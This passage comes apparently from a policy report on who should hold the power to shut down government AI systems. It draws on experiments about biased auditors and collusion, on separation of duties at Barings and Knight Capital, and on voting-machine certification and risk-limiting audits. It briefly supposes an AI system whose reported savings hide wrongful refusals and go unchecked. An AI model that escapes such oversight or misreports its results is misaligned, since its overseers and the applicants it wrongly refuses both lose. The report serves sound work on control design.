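Better incentives can stop an inspector from lying, but they may do less when the inspector sincerely believes a convenient conclusion. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult accounting cases. Half were told that the company being audited had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, against 21% for the others. Their own valuations were also more favorable to the company, but not by a statistically significant amount.

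The eight-point gap is modest, but the only pressure on these auditors was a line in their instructions, and they had reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

A second experiment added a financial incentive for accuracy. It put 112 people into groups of four, consisting of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Besides advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million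 below the experts' figure.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Each combination of role and pay had only nine or ten agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But in a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee and there was still a gap of more than $5 million between the two sides, whether or not the agents had met their clients. In that experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' valuations, but only 25% were.

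These results complicate Tirole's example of the production engineer, who stays honest on a fixed salary as long as nobody can pay bribes. A fixed salary removes the reason to lie, but it does not make people neutral after they have argued for one side. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this, because its auditors reported quantities that somebody else could measure again, and much of the distortion was fabrication. Somebody else could likewise recount the wrongful refusals in a sample of cases. Judging whether a fault is serious enough to justify a shutdown is more like valuing a company, and a builder's engineers could give biased advice about it in good faith.

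As a possible remedy, Moore and colleagues had half of the professional auditors form their own view of the right accounting before judging the company's version. This had no significant effect.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Many professions allow conflicts of interest as long as people disclose them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. They had 147 students play either an estimator, who guessed the value of coins in a jar, or an adviser. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it from about three feet away for ten seconds. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators advised by this second group learned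 of the conflict.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

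Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, and estimators did not discount them enough to offset the increase. The average guess in the last column is close to the true average only because people tended to undervalue the jars. Guesses for individual jars were less accurate with disclosure than without it. The differences in earnings between the two conflicted groups fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

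Cain and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the advisers' suggestions were higher. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may also feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned. Cain and colleagues examine both mechanisms in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

People undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain's dissertation therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but disclosure had again led advisers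 to exaggerate more.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An agency locked into one vendor's software doesn't have the protection of that competition.

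This weakens one solution from economic theory. Grenadier and colleagues would have an agency keep the shutdown decision and ask the better-informed builder for advice, provided the agency knows the direction of the builder's bias. The estimators who received a disclosure knew the direction of their advisers' bias and still did worse. An agency therefore still needs evidence from someone else, even when a vendor discloses that a suspension would cost it fees.

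### Commitment to a failing project

The person who launched a project may keep it going to avoid admitting a mistake, even when they have no money at stake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive research money, while for others a predecessor had already chosen. The students then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided a second sum between the two. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

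The result suggests handing the shutdown decision to somebody new. *Vicarious entrapment* cites two further studies from the 1980s in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation instead of students and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

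Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a 2022 study with mixed results that focused on changing who is responsible. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The effect probably exists in some settings, but an agency should not expect a change of decision-maker to work every time.

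Officials who back a system can have the same problem as its builders. A minister who promised a system to the legislature, or the official who signed the contract, is in much the same position as Staw's executive. CMS may have been in that position too when it refused to delay the Ohio launch of the WISeR pilot, which it had designed itself. Moving shutdown authority from the builder to the official who chose the system would remove the commercial interest but not the personal one. A successor or an official from another department would be less attached, but would need time to learn how the system works.

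### When two people must agree

Adding a second person is the usual protection against one person's bias or dishonesty. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested whether it also creates an opportunity for collusion. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, and nothing otherwise. Over 20 rounds, an honest pair would match about 3.3 times on average. The 20 pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches, and half of the second players reported a match in every round. People who played both roles alone reported an average of 11 matches.

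The second player resembles an overseer who confirms a builder's report. When Weisel and Shalvi paid that player €1 a round whatever happened, matches fell by about half, to 8.3. That was still more than twice the honest level, even though these players gained nothing by lying. Paying the first player the fixed amount instead had a similar effect. The main experiment involved 280 people in Germany, with 20 pairs in each version, and a British experiment with 236 people found the same difference between shared and fixed rewards.

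Players also took cues from each other. All five second players whose partner reported a six in every round claimed a match every time, compared with five of the other 15. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants, also found that in repeated tasks people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased as the task went on. Groups lied less when their dishonesty hurt somebody outside the group. That is mildly encouraging for government systems, though the people who run a faulty benefits system often don't see those it harms.

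*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the common rule that two officials must approve a decision, using a game that, unlike die-rolling games, includes a briber. The briber could send up to 12 units of experimental money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. Either other participants in the session or a donation to Doctors without Borders represented the public.

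In some versions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed. Pairs did corrupt favours more often than single officials, even though either member could veto a favour. If each would do the favour half of the time and they decided independently, the pair would do it only a quarter of the time. The messages suggest that pairs were more corrupt because arguments about profit dominated their discussions and crowded out concern for others.

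Changing the number of people who offer a bribe has had less effect. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people had to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

In Schikora's game, as under the rule that lets either of two holders stop a system, each person can veto the harm. The low rate of missed stops calculated earlier for that rule assumed that the holders judge independently. If they talk to each other and both gain from the system, they could miss more stops than one holder alone. However, Schikora's officials shared the bribe. An overseer with no stake in the system is more like Weisel and Shalvi's second player on a fixed payment, who lied less but did not always tell the truth.

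### From repeated tasks to a rare shutdown

Most of these tasks had low stakes and were repeated often. The dice players had 20 rounds and the coin estimators had six, with a few dollars or euros at stake each time. Even the Gujarat auditors visited each plant three times a year. A government might decide only once in a system's lifetime whether to shut it down, and a wrong decision could leave thousands of people without benefits.

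The results apply most directly to the routine checks that come before a shutdown. An agency could copy the Gujarat method by having clinicians or caseworkers, neither chosen nor paid by the vendor, re-examine a random fifth of the cases its AI system refused. For a system that refuses 10,000 requests, that means 2,000 second reviews, which would be expensive. But in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300, while warning that both figures rest on strong assumptions. A measured rate of wrongful refusals would give whoever holds shutdown authority firmer evidence than the builder's opinion.

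An accuracy bonus would be much harder to apply to shutdown decisions. An engineering college can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but once an agency has stopped a system, nobody can observe the harm it would have done. Shutdowns are also rare, so officials get little chance to learn from experience. In the coin experiment, estimators' guesses did not improve even though they learned the true value of the jar after each of the last three rounds.

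It is unclear how people would behave with far more at stake. Weisel and Shalvi doubled the payments in Britain and found no change in dishonesty, but Leib and colleagues found that, across studies, dishonesty was greater when financial incentives were higher and lower in the field than in laboratories. Journalists and courts will examine a public shutdown afterwards, which might make officials more careful or more defensive.

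These experiments also barely address the misuse of a power to shut things down. Participants could hide pollution, inflate a price or take a bribe, but they could not switch off a useful service to win a better contract. The Gujarat reform did guard against a related abuse, since an auditor on a fixed fee could not legitimately charge a plant more to avoid a bad report. But the auditors only supplied information. The regulator kept the power to cut off a plant's electricity, so the trial did not test whether independent inspectors would use that power well.

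## Separation of duties in financial controls

Accountants have long divided work so that no one person can both take money and hide the theft. The Gujarat scheme divided work between auditors and the regulator in much the same way.

The classic division has four parts: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction and reconciling the records. Suppose a translation company bills an agency for $48,000. A programme manager who knows the work is finished approves the bill. A payments officer, who can use the agency's bank account but cannot approve bills, sends the money. A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger. At the end of the month, a fourth employee compares the ledger with the bank statement and looks into any difference.

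If the payments officer sends the $48,000 to a friend, the bank statement will show the wrong recipient. If the bookkeeper invents a bill, no money leaves the account. But a payments officer who also keeps the ledger can pay the friend and record the payment as office supplies. If the same officer also does the monthly comparison, the theft could continue for years.

An AI shutdown can follow the same pattern:

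| Duty | In the payment | In the shutdown of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The manager approves the bill | An official decides that the system must stop |
| Hold the asset | The payments officer sends the money | An engineer with access cuts the system off |
| Record | The bookkeeper enters the payment | A log that the engineer cannot edit stores the order and the time |
| Reconcile | A fourth employee compares ledger and bank statement | Somebody else checks that no cases still reach the system |

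The US government's rules for separating duties are in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which took effect with the 2026 fiscal year. GAO tells managers to assign different people to authorise transactions, process and record them, review them, and handle the related assets. It warns that this cannot fully prevent fraud, because two or more employees may collude.

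When an office has too few people to separate duties, GAO tells its managers to design other controls. More generally, it advises managers who cannot prevent a problem to detect it faster. In a team of three, for example, the engineer who writes a change to an AI system may also have to install it, so another department could read the access log every morning. That may be enough to catch a theft, but a system that decides 5,000 cases a day could make thousands of bad decisions before anyone opened the log.

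In a circular on internal control, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) complained that earlier versions had deferred too much to outside bodies such as GAO, whose views are "not binding on the Executive Branch". The circular still lists separation of duties among the common controls, so the disagreement is more about authority than about the controls themselves. An overseer of government AI could end up in GAO's position, with standards that agencies broadly accept but that it has no power to enforce.

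### From ledgers to software

Early research on computer security concentrated on secrecy, largely because of military needs. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that most businesses care more about whether their data are correct than whether they are secret. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that a stock list or ledger has a physical counterpart, so somebody can check it by counting the goods or money. Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

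The *Handbook of Information Security Management* describes two main elements of the Clark–Wilson model: separation of duties and the "well-formed transaction". The second lets staff change important data only through approved programs. For instance, a clerk can enter a bill in the accounts program but cannot open the ledger file and type over a figure. Clark and Wilson added that whoever certifies a program must not have the right to run it. Under that rule, a company that used its own AI to decide Medicare requests would need someone else to certify the software.

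Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls for federal systems. It requires an agency to identify which duties it needs to separate and to set each person's access rights to match. NIST's guidance adds that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. Otherwise, one person could open a system to an intruder and erase the evidence.

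For the same reason, many organisations do not let programmers release their own code to the live system. GAO suggests separating the design, testing and implementation of new systems, and calls for independent review of later changes. A dishonest programmer with full control could add a line that pays small sums into a private account, then delete it before an audit. A colleague who checks the code may also notice honest mistakes.

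Separation of duties slows urgent repairs, so many organisations keep an emergency account that lets an engineer change the live system immediately. The account records everything the engineer does, and a colleague reviews the record afterwards. A builder's right to suspend an AI system for a few hours could work the same way.

### Barings, 1995

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed because one employee in Singapore both made trades and controlled the records of them. Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. The bank allowed him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other, a strategy it considered low-risk. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices.

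He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades, so he could alter the details of his own transactions and hide the losses in secret accounts. According to the Herald, one of these was account 88888, which he kept out of his reports to London.

A futures exchange demands quick cash deposits to cover losing positions, and Leeson got most of that cash from London. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, told Parliament that nobody in London had independently checked Leeson's requests or tried to match them to known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers apparently believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, although those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

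Barings' hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, when the bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. By February 27, 1995, the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1995), a summary of the official inquiry, says Barings might have survived if someone had found the losses in December 1994.

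Barings had a timely warning in August 1994, when its internal auditors examined the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson stop running the back office, but managers did not make the change. The external auditor in Singapore judged the office's controls satisfactory. A separate Singapore government inquiry found that Baring Securities had received details of the margin calls, the exchange's demands for deposits, every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. The Independent quotes the inquiry's conclusion that managers could have learnt of account 88888 if they had taken any steps to investigate.

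The fraud would have been much harder to hide if Leeson had not also run the back office. But staff in London could already have reconciled his requests for cash with his trades, and nobody did. Managers also had reasons not to look closely. At one point Leeson's supposedly safe trades produced over 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business, and Barings had set aside £102 million for bonuses in its draft 1994 accounts. The British inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone, but it blamed confused management and failed controls for the delay in discovering the losses.

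An AI system that reports large savings could attract as little suspicion as Leeson's profits did. Barings' auditors also had to rely on managers to act on their advice, as would an AI system's overseers if they could only make recommendations.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its own software flooded the market with orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, gives the sequence:

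1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. They did not retest the old function.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.
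4. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending new orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled.
6. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and nothing linked the limit to an automatic stop.
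7. While the system was still trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a rival, Getco.

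Knight both built and operated the software and lost an average of about $10 million for every minute it ran, so its staff had a strong incentive to stop the orders. But they could not quickly tell where the orders were coming from. The SEC found that they had no procedures for such an incident and needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system. The economic model, in which a builder delays because it bears little of the harm, does not explain this failure well.

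Knight also weakens the argument that the builder should decide because it knows the system best. The engineers used their knowledge to try to repair the live system, and their repair made things worse. An automatic rule that blocked further orders once the account passed its $2 million limit would not have required anyone to understand the fault. A second technician might have prevented the incident, and the SEC said a written procedure for a simple double-check could have.

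Knight's compliance reviewers had missed these weaknesses. They focused on listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, and did not ask what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. A senior member of the business unit had to approve each review, which gave the people under review a say in its result. In October 2011, a different system had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could fail in similar ways.

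### Who may control a trading limit

The SEC fined Knight for violating Rule 15c3-5, the closest legal parallel to a rule about who may hold an AI system's off switch. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Before it took effect, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, sometimes without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, for a total of $720 million in two minutes.

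The broker must now have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", which means that the broker's own staff must be able to watch them in real time and only those staff may decide to change them. An independent company can design, build, host and maintain the software if the broker examines it properly, but the company can adjust a limit only when the broker specifically instructs it to.

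Neither the customer nor its affiliates may control the broker's checks or supply the software for them. The SEC's two main reasons were that the broker is responsible for all trading under its identifier and takes the immediate financial risk, and that a customer running the checks would, in effect, be policing itself. Some firms objected that customers' technology could be just as good, and one warned that the delays from independent checks "could destroy the business model" for certain traders. The SEC accepted that some customers had effective systems but kept the ban.

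Customers can still add stricter limits of their own, so a hedge fund can stop its own trading at any time, but only the broker can relax the broker's limits. The same arrangement for government AI would let a vendor restrict or suspend its system, but not overrule the agency's limits or restart a system the agency had stopped. The agency would also need a cut-off built by someone other than the vendor.

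As an exception, the rule lets a broker assign certain legal checks, such as watching for market manipulation, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better information about the final client. The first broker remains responsible for these checks and must keep reviewing the customer's work. It can never hand over the financial limits, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A vendor could similarly monitor an AI system for faults that only its engineers would recognise, while the agency kept control of the cut-off.

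Copying the rule directly is risky for two reasons. First, a hedge fund that stops trading mainly hurts itself, but a vendor that suspends a benefits system hurts the people waiting for decisions, so it is more dangerous to let the vendor add restrictions freely. Second, a broker loses money when it lets a customer trade recklessly, whereas an agency may save money when its software wrongly refuses claims. The agency therefore has less reason than a broker to use its control well.

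An organization can also have exclusive control formally without exercising it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that rely on vendors' tools without understanding them, or let a trading venue set their limits without their input. An agency that accepted its vendor's default settings would make the same mistake.

Exchanges, like brokers, can stop harmful trading. Many offer kill switches that cancel a broker's open orders and block new ones. They also operate circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves whether or not any broker agrees. For example, at most times of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index triggers a 15-minute halt of the whole US stock market. Letting either the broker or the exchange stop trading makes unnecessary halts more likely, but markets can tolerate some of them because they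 are short and the terms for reopening are known in advance.

An exchange's circuit breakers react to prices, so a fault that barely moves prices may not trigger them, even if the broker loses a great deal in heavily traded shares. Circuit breakers and the broker's own limits therefore work better together than either would alone, partly because they rely on different measurements.

### Evidence that the controls work

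Barings and Knight are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often separation of duties succeeds. Broader evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls every year, and larger companies must also obtain their auditor's opinion on them. It bars an auditor from designing a client's financial information systems, because the auditor would then be checking its own work. A board committee, rather than the managers, now chooses the auditor. The company still pays the fee, whereas a central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial.

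Researchers have used the resulting disclosures to compare companies. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) found that companies with serious control weaknesses tended to be smaller, younger and financially weaker than others. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that companies with weaknesses had less reliable accounting estimates, which improved after auditors confirmed that the companies had repaired their controls.

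The improvement is encouraging, but neither study is an experiment, and a company that repairs its controls may also hire a better finance director or recover from a crisis. Serious weaknesses also include many problems besides poor separation of duties, so the results do not isolate the effect of separating them. The controls are expensive, particularly for small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted many of them from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on their controls. A small agency with one modest AI tool might have a similar case for lighter rules.

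The 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners gathered from its members. Just over half involved missing controls or someone overriding existing ones. Losses were typically larger when several people took part, which fits GAO's warning about collusion, although large frauds may need more people. The survey covers only discovered frauds and cannot count thefts that separation of duties prevented.

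### Where the comparison with money breaks down

The accountant's fourth step, reconciliation, needs an independent record of the right answer. The $48,000 in the ledger should match the $48,000 on the bank statement, and even a junior employee can spot a difference. When an AI system refuses a steroid injection, there is no second record to check whether the patient needed it. Another clinician can review the case, but clinicians sometimes disagree.

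Reviewing a sample of refusals helps but leaves some uncertainty. If reviewers examined 200 random refusals and judged 20 of them wrong, the true rate of wrongful refusals would probably be between about 6% and 15%. An agency that had promised to suspend the system if the rate exceeded 10% still wouldn't know whether it had to.

An agency can still reconcile some parts of an AI system's work exactly. It can compare the number of cases it sent with the number of decisions it received, or the software version in use with the one it approved. After a shutdown, it can use network records to confirm that the vendor's computers no longer receive cases. Separation of duties should therefore work well for carrying out and verifying a shutdown, but it helps less with deciding whether one is necessary.

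Errors in finance also tend to surface eventually, because somebody runs out of money. Leeson could no longer hide his losses once they exceeded the bank's capital. A wrongful refusal, by contrast, costs the applicant money and reduces the agency's spending, so such errors could continue for years without a shortfall that forces the agency to look.

Payments and AI shutdowns differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A payment usually needs two signatures because leaving a bill unpaid for a day or two does little harm. If an AI shutdown needed two signatures, the system would keep running until both signatories agreed. Dual control is better suited to launching an AI system, changing it or restarting it after a fault, because these decisions are more like making a payment. Requiring a second signature for a shutdown makes more sense where the agency has no good fallback.

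## Separation of duties in election administration

Private companies write the software that counts most American votes, and county offices run it. This software is harder to check than a ledger because the ballot is secret, so an auditor cannot ask a voter whether the machine recorded the right choice. Federal and state law therefore divide the work among several bodies, and the manufacturer does not decide whether its machines stay in use.

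### Who does what with a voting machine

| Body | Task | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Builds and maintains the system | Can stop selling or supporting it |
| Accredited laboratory | Tests the system against federal standards | Can report that it fails |
| Federal commission | Certifies the system | Can withdraw the federal certificate |
| State's chief election official | Approves the system for use in the state | Can withdraw approval or attach conditions |
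| County election office | Sets up and runs the machines | Can take a faulty machine out of service |
| County canvassing board | Checks the totals and certifies the result | Usually none |

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and made it responsible for standards, testing and certification, according to the EAC's rulebook for laboratories, the *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). The standards are voluntary (EAC, *Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*, 2026), so a federal certificate matters most where a state requires one.

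To get a certificate, a manufacturer registers with the EAC and submits its system to an accredited laboratory. EAC staff then review the laboratory's report and decide. The EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* lists "employment" of the laboratory among the steps, and the manufacturer pays it. Plants in Gujarat hired their auditors in the same way, and the regulator's power to strike auditors off did not keep them honest, so the EAC's power to revoke a laboratory's accreditation may not be enough either. This gives a state a reason to commission its own tests, though it does not prove that voting-machine laboratories slant their results.

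Oversight of voting machines continues after certification. The EAC's *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026) describes field reviews and the collection of anomaly reports. States also monitor their machines. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Withdrwawal of certification;gounds* (2025) lets the secretary of state withdraw approval if a county board reports a significant problem, or if the vendor fails to give notice of a significant hardware or software change. In Ohio, the county board that operates the machines can therefore report a problem, but a state official decides whether to withdraw approval.

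A vendor can also lose approval by refusing an inspection. On September 1, 2026, the Texas Secretary of State (2026) suspended old Diebold systems, without having to prove that their software was faulty, because Liberty Vote, the company now responsible for them, had declined to resubmit them for examination.

### California withdraws its machines

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state in January 2007 and announced a "top-to-bottom review" of voting systems that the state and the federal government had already certified. Computer scientists from the University of California carried it out between May 31 and July 20. According to the Secretary of State's office, separate teams read the source code, attacked the machines, examined the documents and tested access for disabled voters. The reviewers found security weaknesses in every system they tested.

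On August 3, Bowen withdrew approval of three vendors' voting systems and reapproved them the same day on stricter terms, as Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports. Scanners that read paper ballots stayed in use, with tighter security and more auditing. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia machines that recorded votes directly in computer memory only for early voting and, on election day, to provide one machine per polling place for voters with disabilities. They had to hand-count every vote cast on these machines. Similar machines from Hart InterCivic remained in general use under new conditions.

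State law allowed a withdrawal to affect only elections at least six months away. The presidential primary was on February 5, 2008, so Bowen met the limit with two days to spare. The rule protects counties from losing their equipment just before an election, but it could also keep a machine with a newly discovered flaw in use for up to six months.

The decision affected 21 of the state's 58 counties most. Stephen Weir, who led the association of county election officials, estimated that switching would cost about $18 million if counties sent all their paper ballots to the central scanners they already owned, and $66 million if they put new scanners in some 10,000 polling places. Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* also reports Bowen's reply that some contracts required vendors to supply certified equipment, and so to replace any system that lost approval. Such a clause shifts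 part of the cost of a shutdown from the operator to the builder. California could also fall back on paper ballots, which at least two-thirds of its voters had used in the previous election.

County officials objected to how the review was done. CSAC (2007), the state association of counties, supported its aims but complained that Bowen had left election officials out despite repeated requests. Others said that the researchers had information and time that real attackers would lack, and that nobody had tested the locks, seals and procedures that counties use to protect the machines. The last objection has some merit, since a flaw that looks serious in a laboratory may be hard to exploit in a guarded room. Bowen replied that the testers had altered results on the Sequoia system and hidden their tracks without the source code or a password. An insider would also already have much of the information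 that these critics said real attackers would lack.

In March 2007 Bowen gave the fourth large vendor, ES&S, 30 days to deliver a working copy of InkaVote Plus, a system used in Los Angeles County, along with its source code and payment for the review. ES&S delivered everything on June 26, too late for the university's teams to test the system. Bowen then withdrew its approval on the ground that obstructing the review was enough to make the system unacceptable. When hired experts later examined it, they removed its tamper-proof seals with household chemicals and found no evidence that the software protected its logs from alteration.

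InkaVote returned in January 2008 in a narrower role, warning voters about mistakes on their ballots but not counting votes. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* required counties to reinstall the software from a copy supplied by the federal testing laboratory or the state, not the vendor. It also barred poll workers from taking part in the manual audit of their own precinct.

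In California, the vendor thus paid for the examination and the state chose the examiners, a combination the federal programme does not use. The main weakness was that the state depended on what vendors chose to reveal between reviews. In 2009, after withdrawing approval of another version of the former Diebold software, Bowen sponsored a bill to make vendors report flaws they discovered. Her successor Alex Padilla withdrew the last approvals for that product line in August 2019, twelve years after the review.

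### Software independence

Reviewers can miss a flaw, and a vendor can introduce a new one after the review. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a way to rely less on reviews. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result.

A software-independent voting system may contain software errors that nobody has found, but if one changes the winner, somebody must be able to discover that the result is wrong. Suppose a machine stores votes only in memory, and a faulty program moves every tenth vote from one candidate to the other. A recount reads the same altered memory and gives the same wrong total, so the system is not software-independent. If voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, the same fault leaves the paper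 unchanged and a hand count exposes it. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, gives such scanners as an example of a software-independent system, along with some systems that rely on cryptography.

If a cryptographic check proves that somebody altered the votes but cannot recover the original votes, the only remedy may be a new election. Rivest therefore also defines a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Intact paper ballots meet this test.

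Paper ballots make an overseer less dependent on the builder. A state that relies on inspecting source code needs the vendor's cooperation and reviewers skilled enough to find a hidden fault. With paper ballots, people who have never seen the code can discover a wrong result, but only if someone reads the ballots.

### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against a random sample of paper ballots. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a winner who actually lost. The audit proceeds in steps:

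1. The county lists how many ballots are in each box and commits itself to the machine's results.
2. Officials set the risk limit, for example at 10%.
3. They pick ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start the random-number generator.
4. Teams read the chosen ballots by eye and record the votes.
5. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the teams draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted every one by hand, and the hand count decides the result.

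In a comparison audit, the method Colorado uses, the teams check each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the machines report 55,000 votes for one candidate and 45,000 for the other. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so if the reported winner did not win, the machines must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5% of the total. A randomly chosen ballot would then match its record at most 95% of the time, and the chance that 45 ballots in a row all match would be at most 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. Forty-five matching ballots are therefore enough to confirm the winner at a 10% risk limit. If any ballot does not match, the teams need a larger sample.

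For machines that keep no separate record of each ballot, the teams can run a ballot-polling audit using BRAVO, a test that Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. In the same contest, they start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.1 for every sampled vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 for every vote for the loser, and stop when it reaches 10. If the contest was really a tie, each sampled ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the number by a tenth, which makes the audit a fair bet. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of turning $1 into $10, so the audit has at most a 10% chance of confirming the wrong winner.

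The following sample sizes assume two candidates, a 10% risk limit and accurate machines.

| Reported result | Comparison audit: ballots needed | Ballot-polling audit: average number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 22 | about 120 |
| 55% to 45% | 45 | about 470 |
| 52% to 48% | 114 | about 2,900 |
| 51% to 49% | 230 | about 11,600 |

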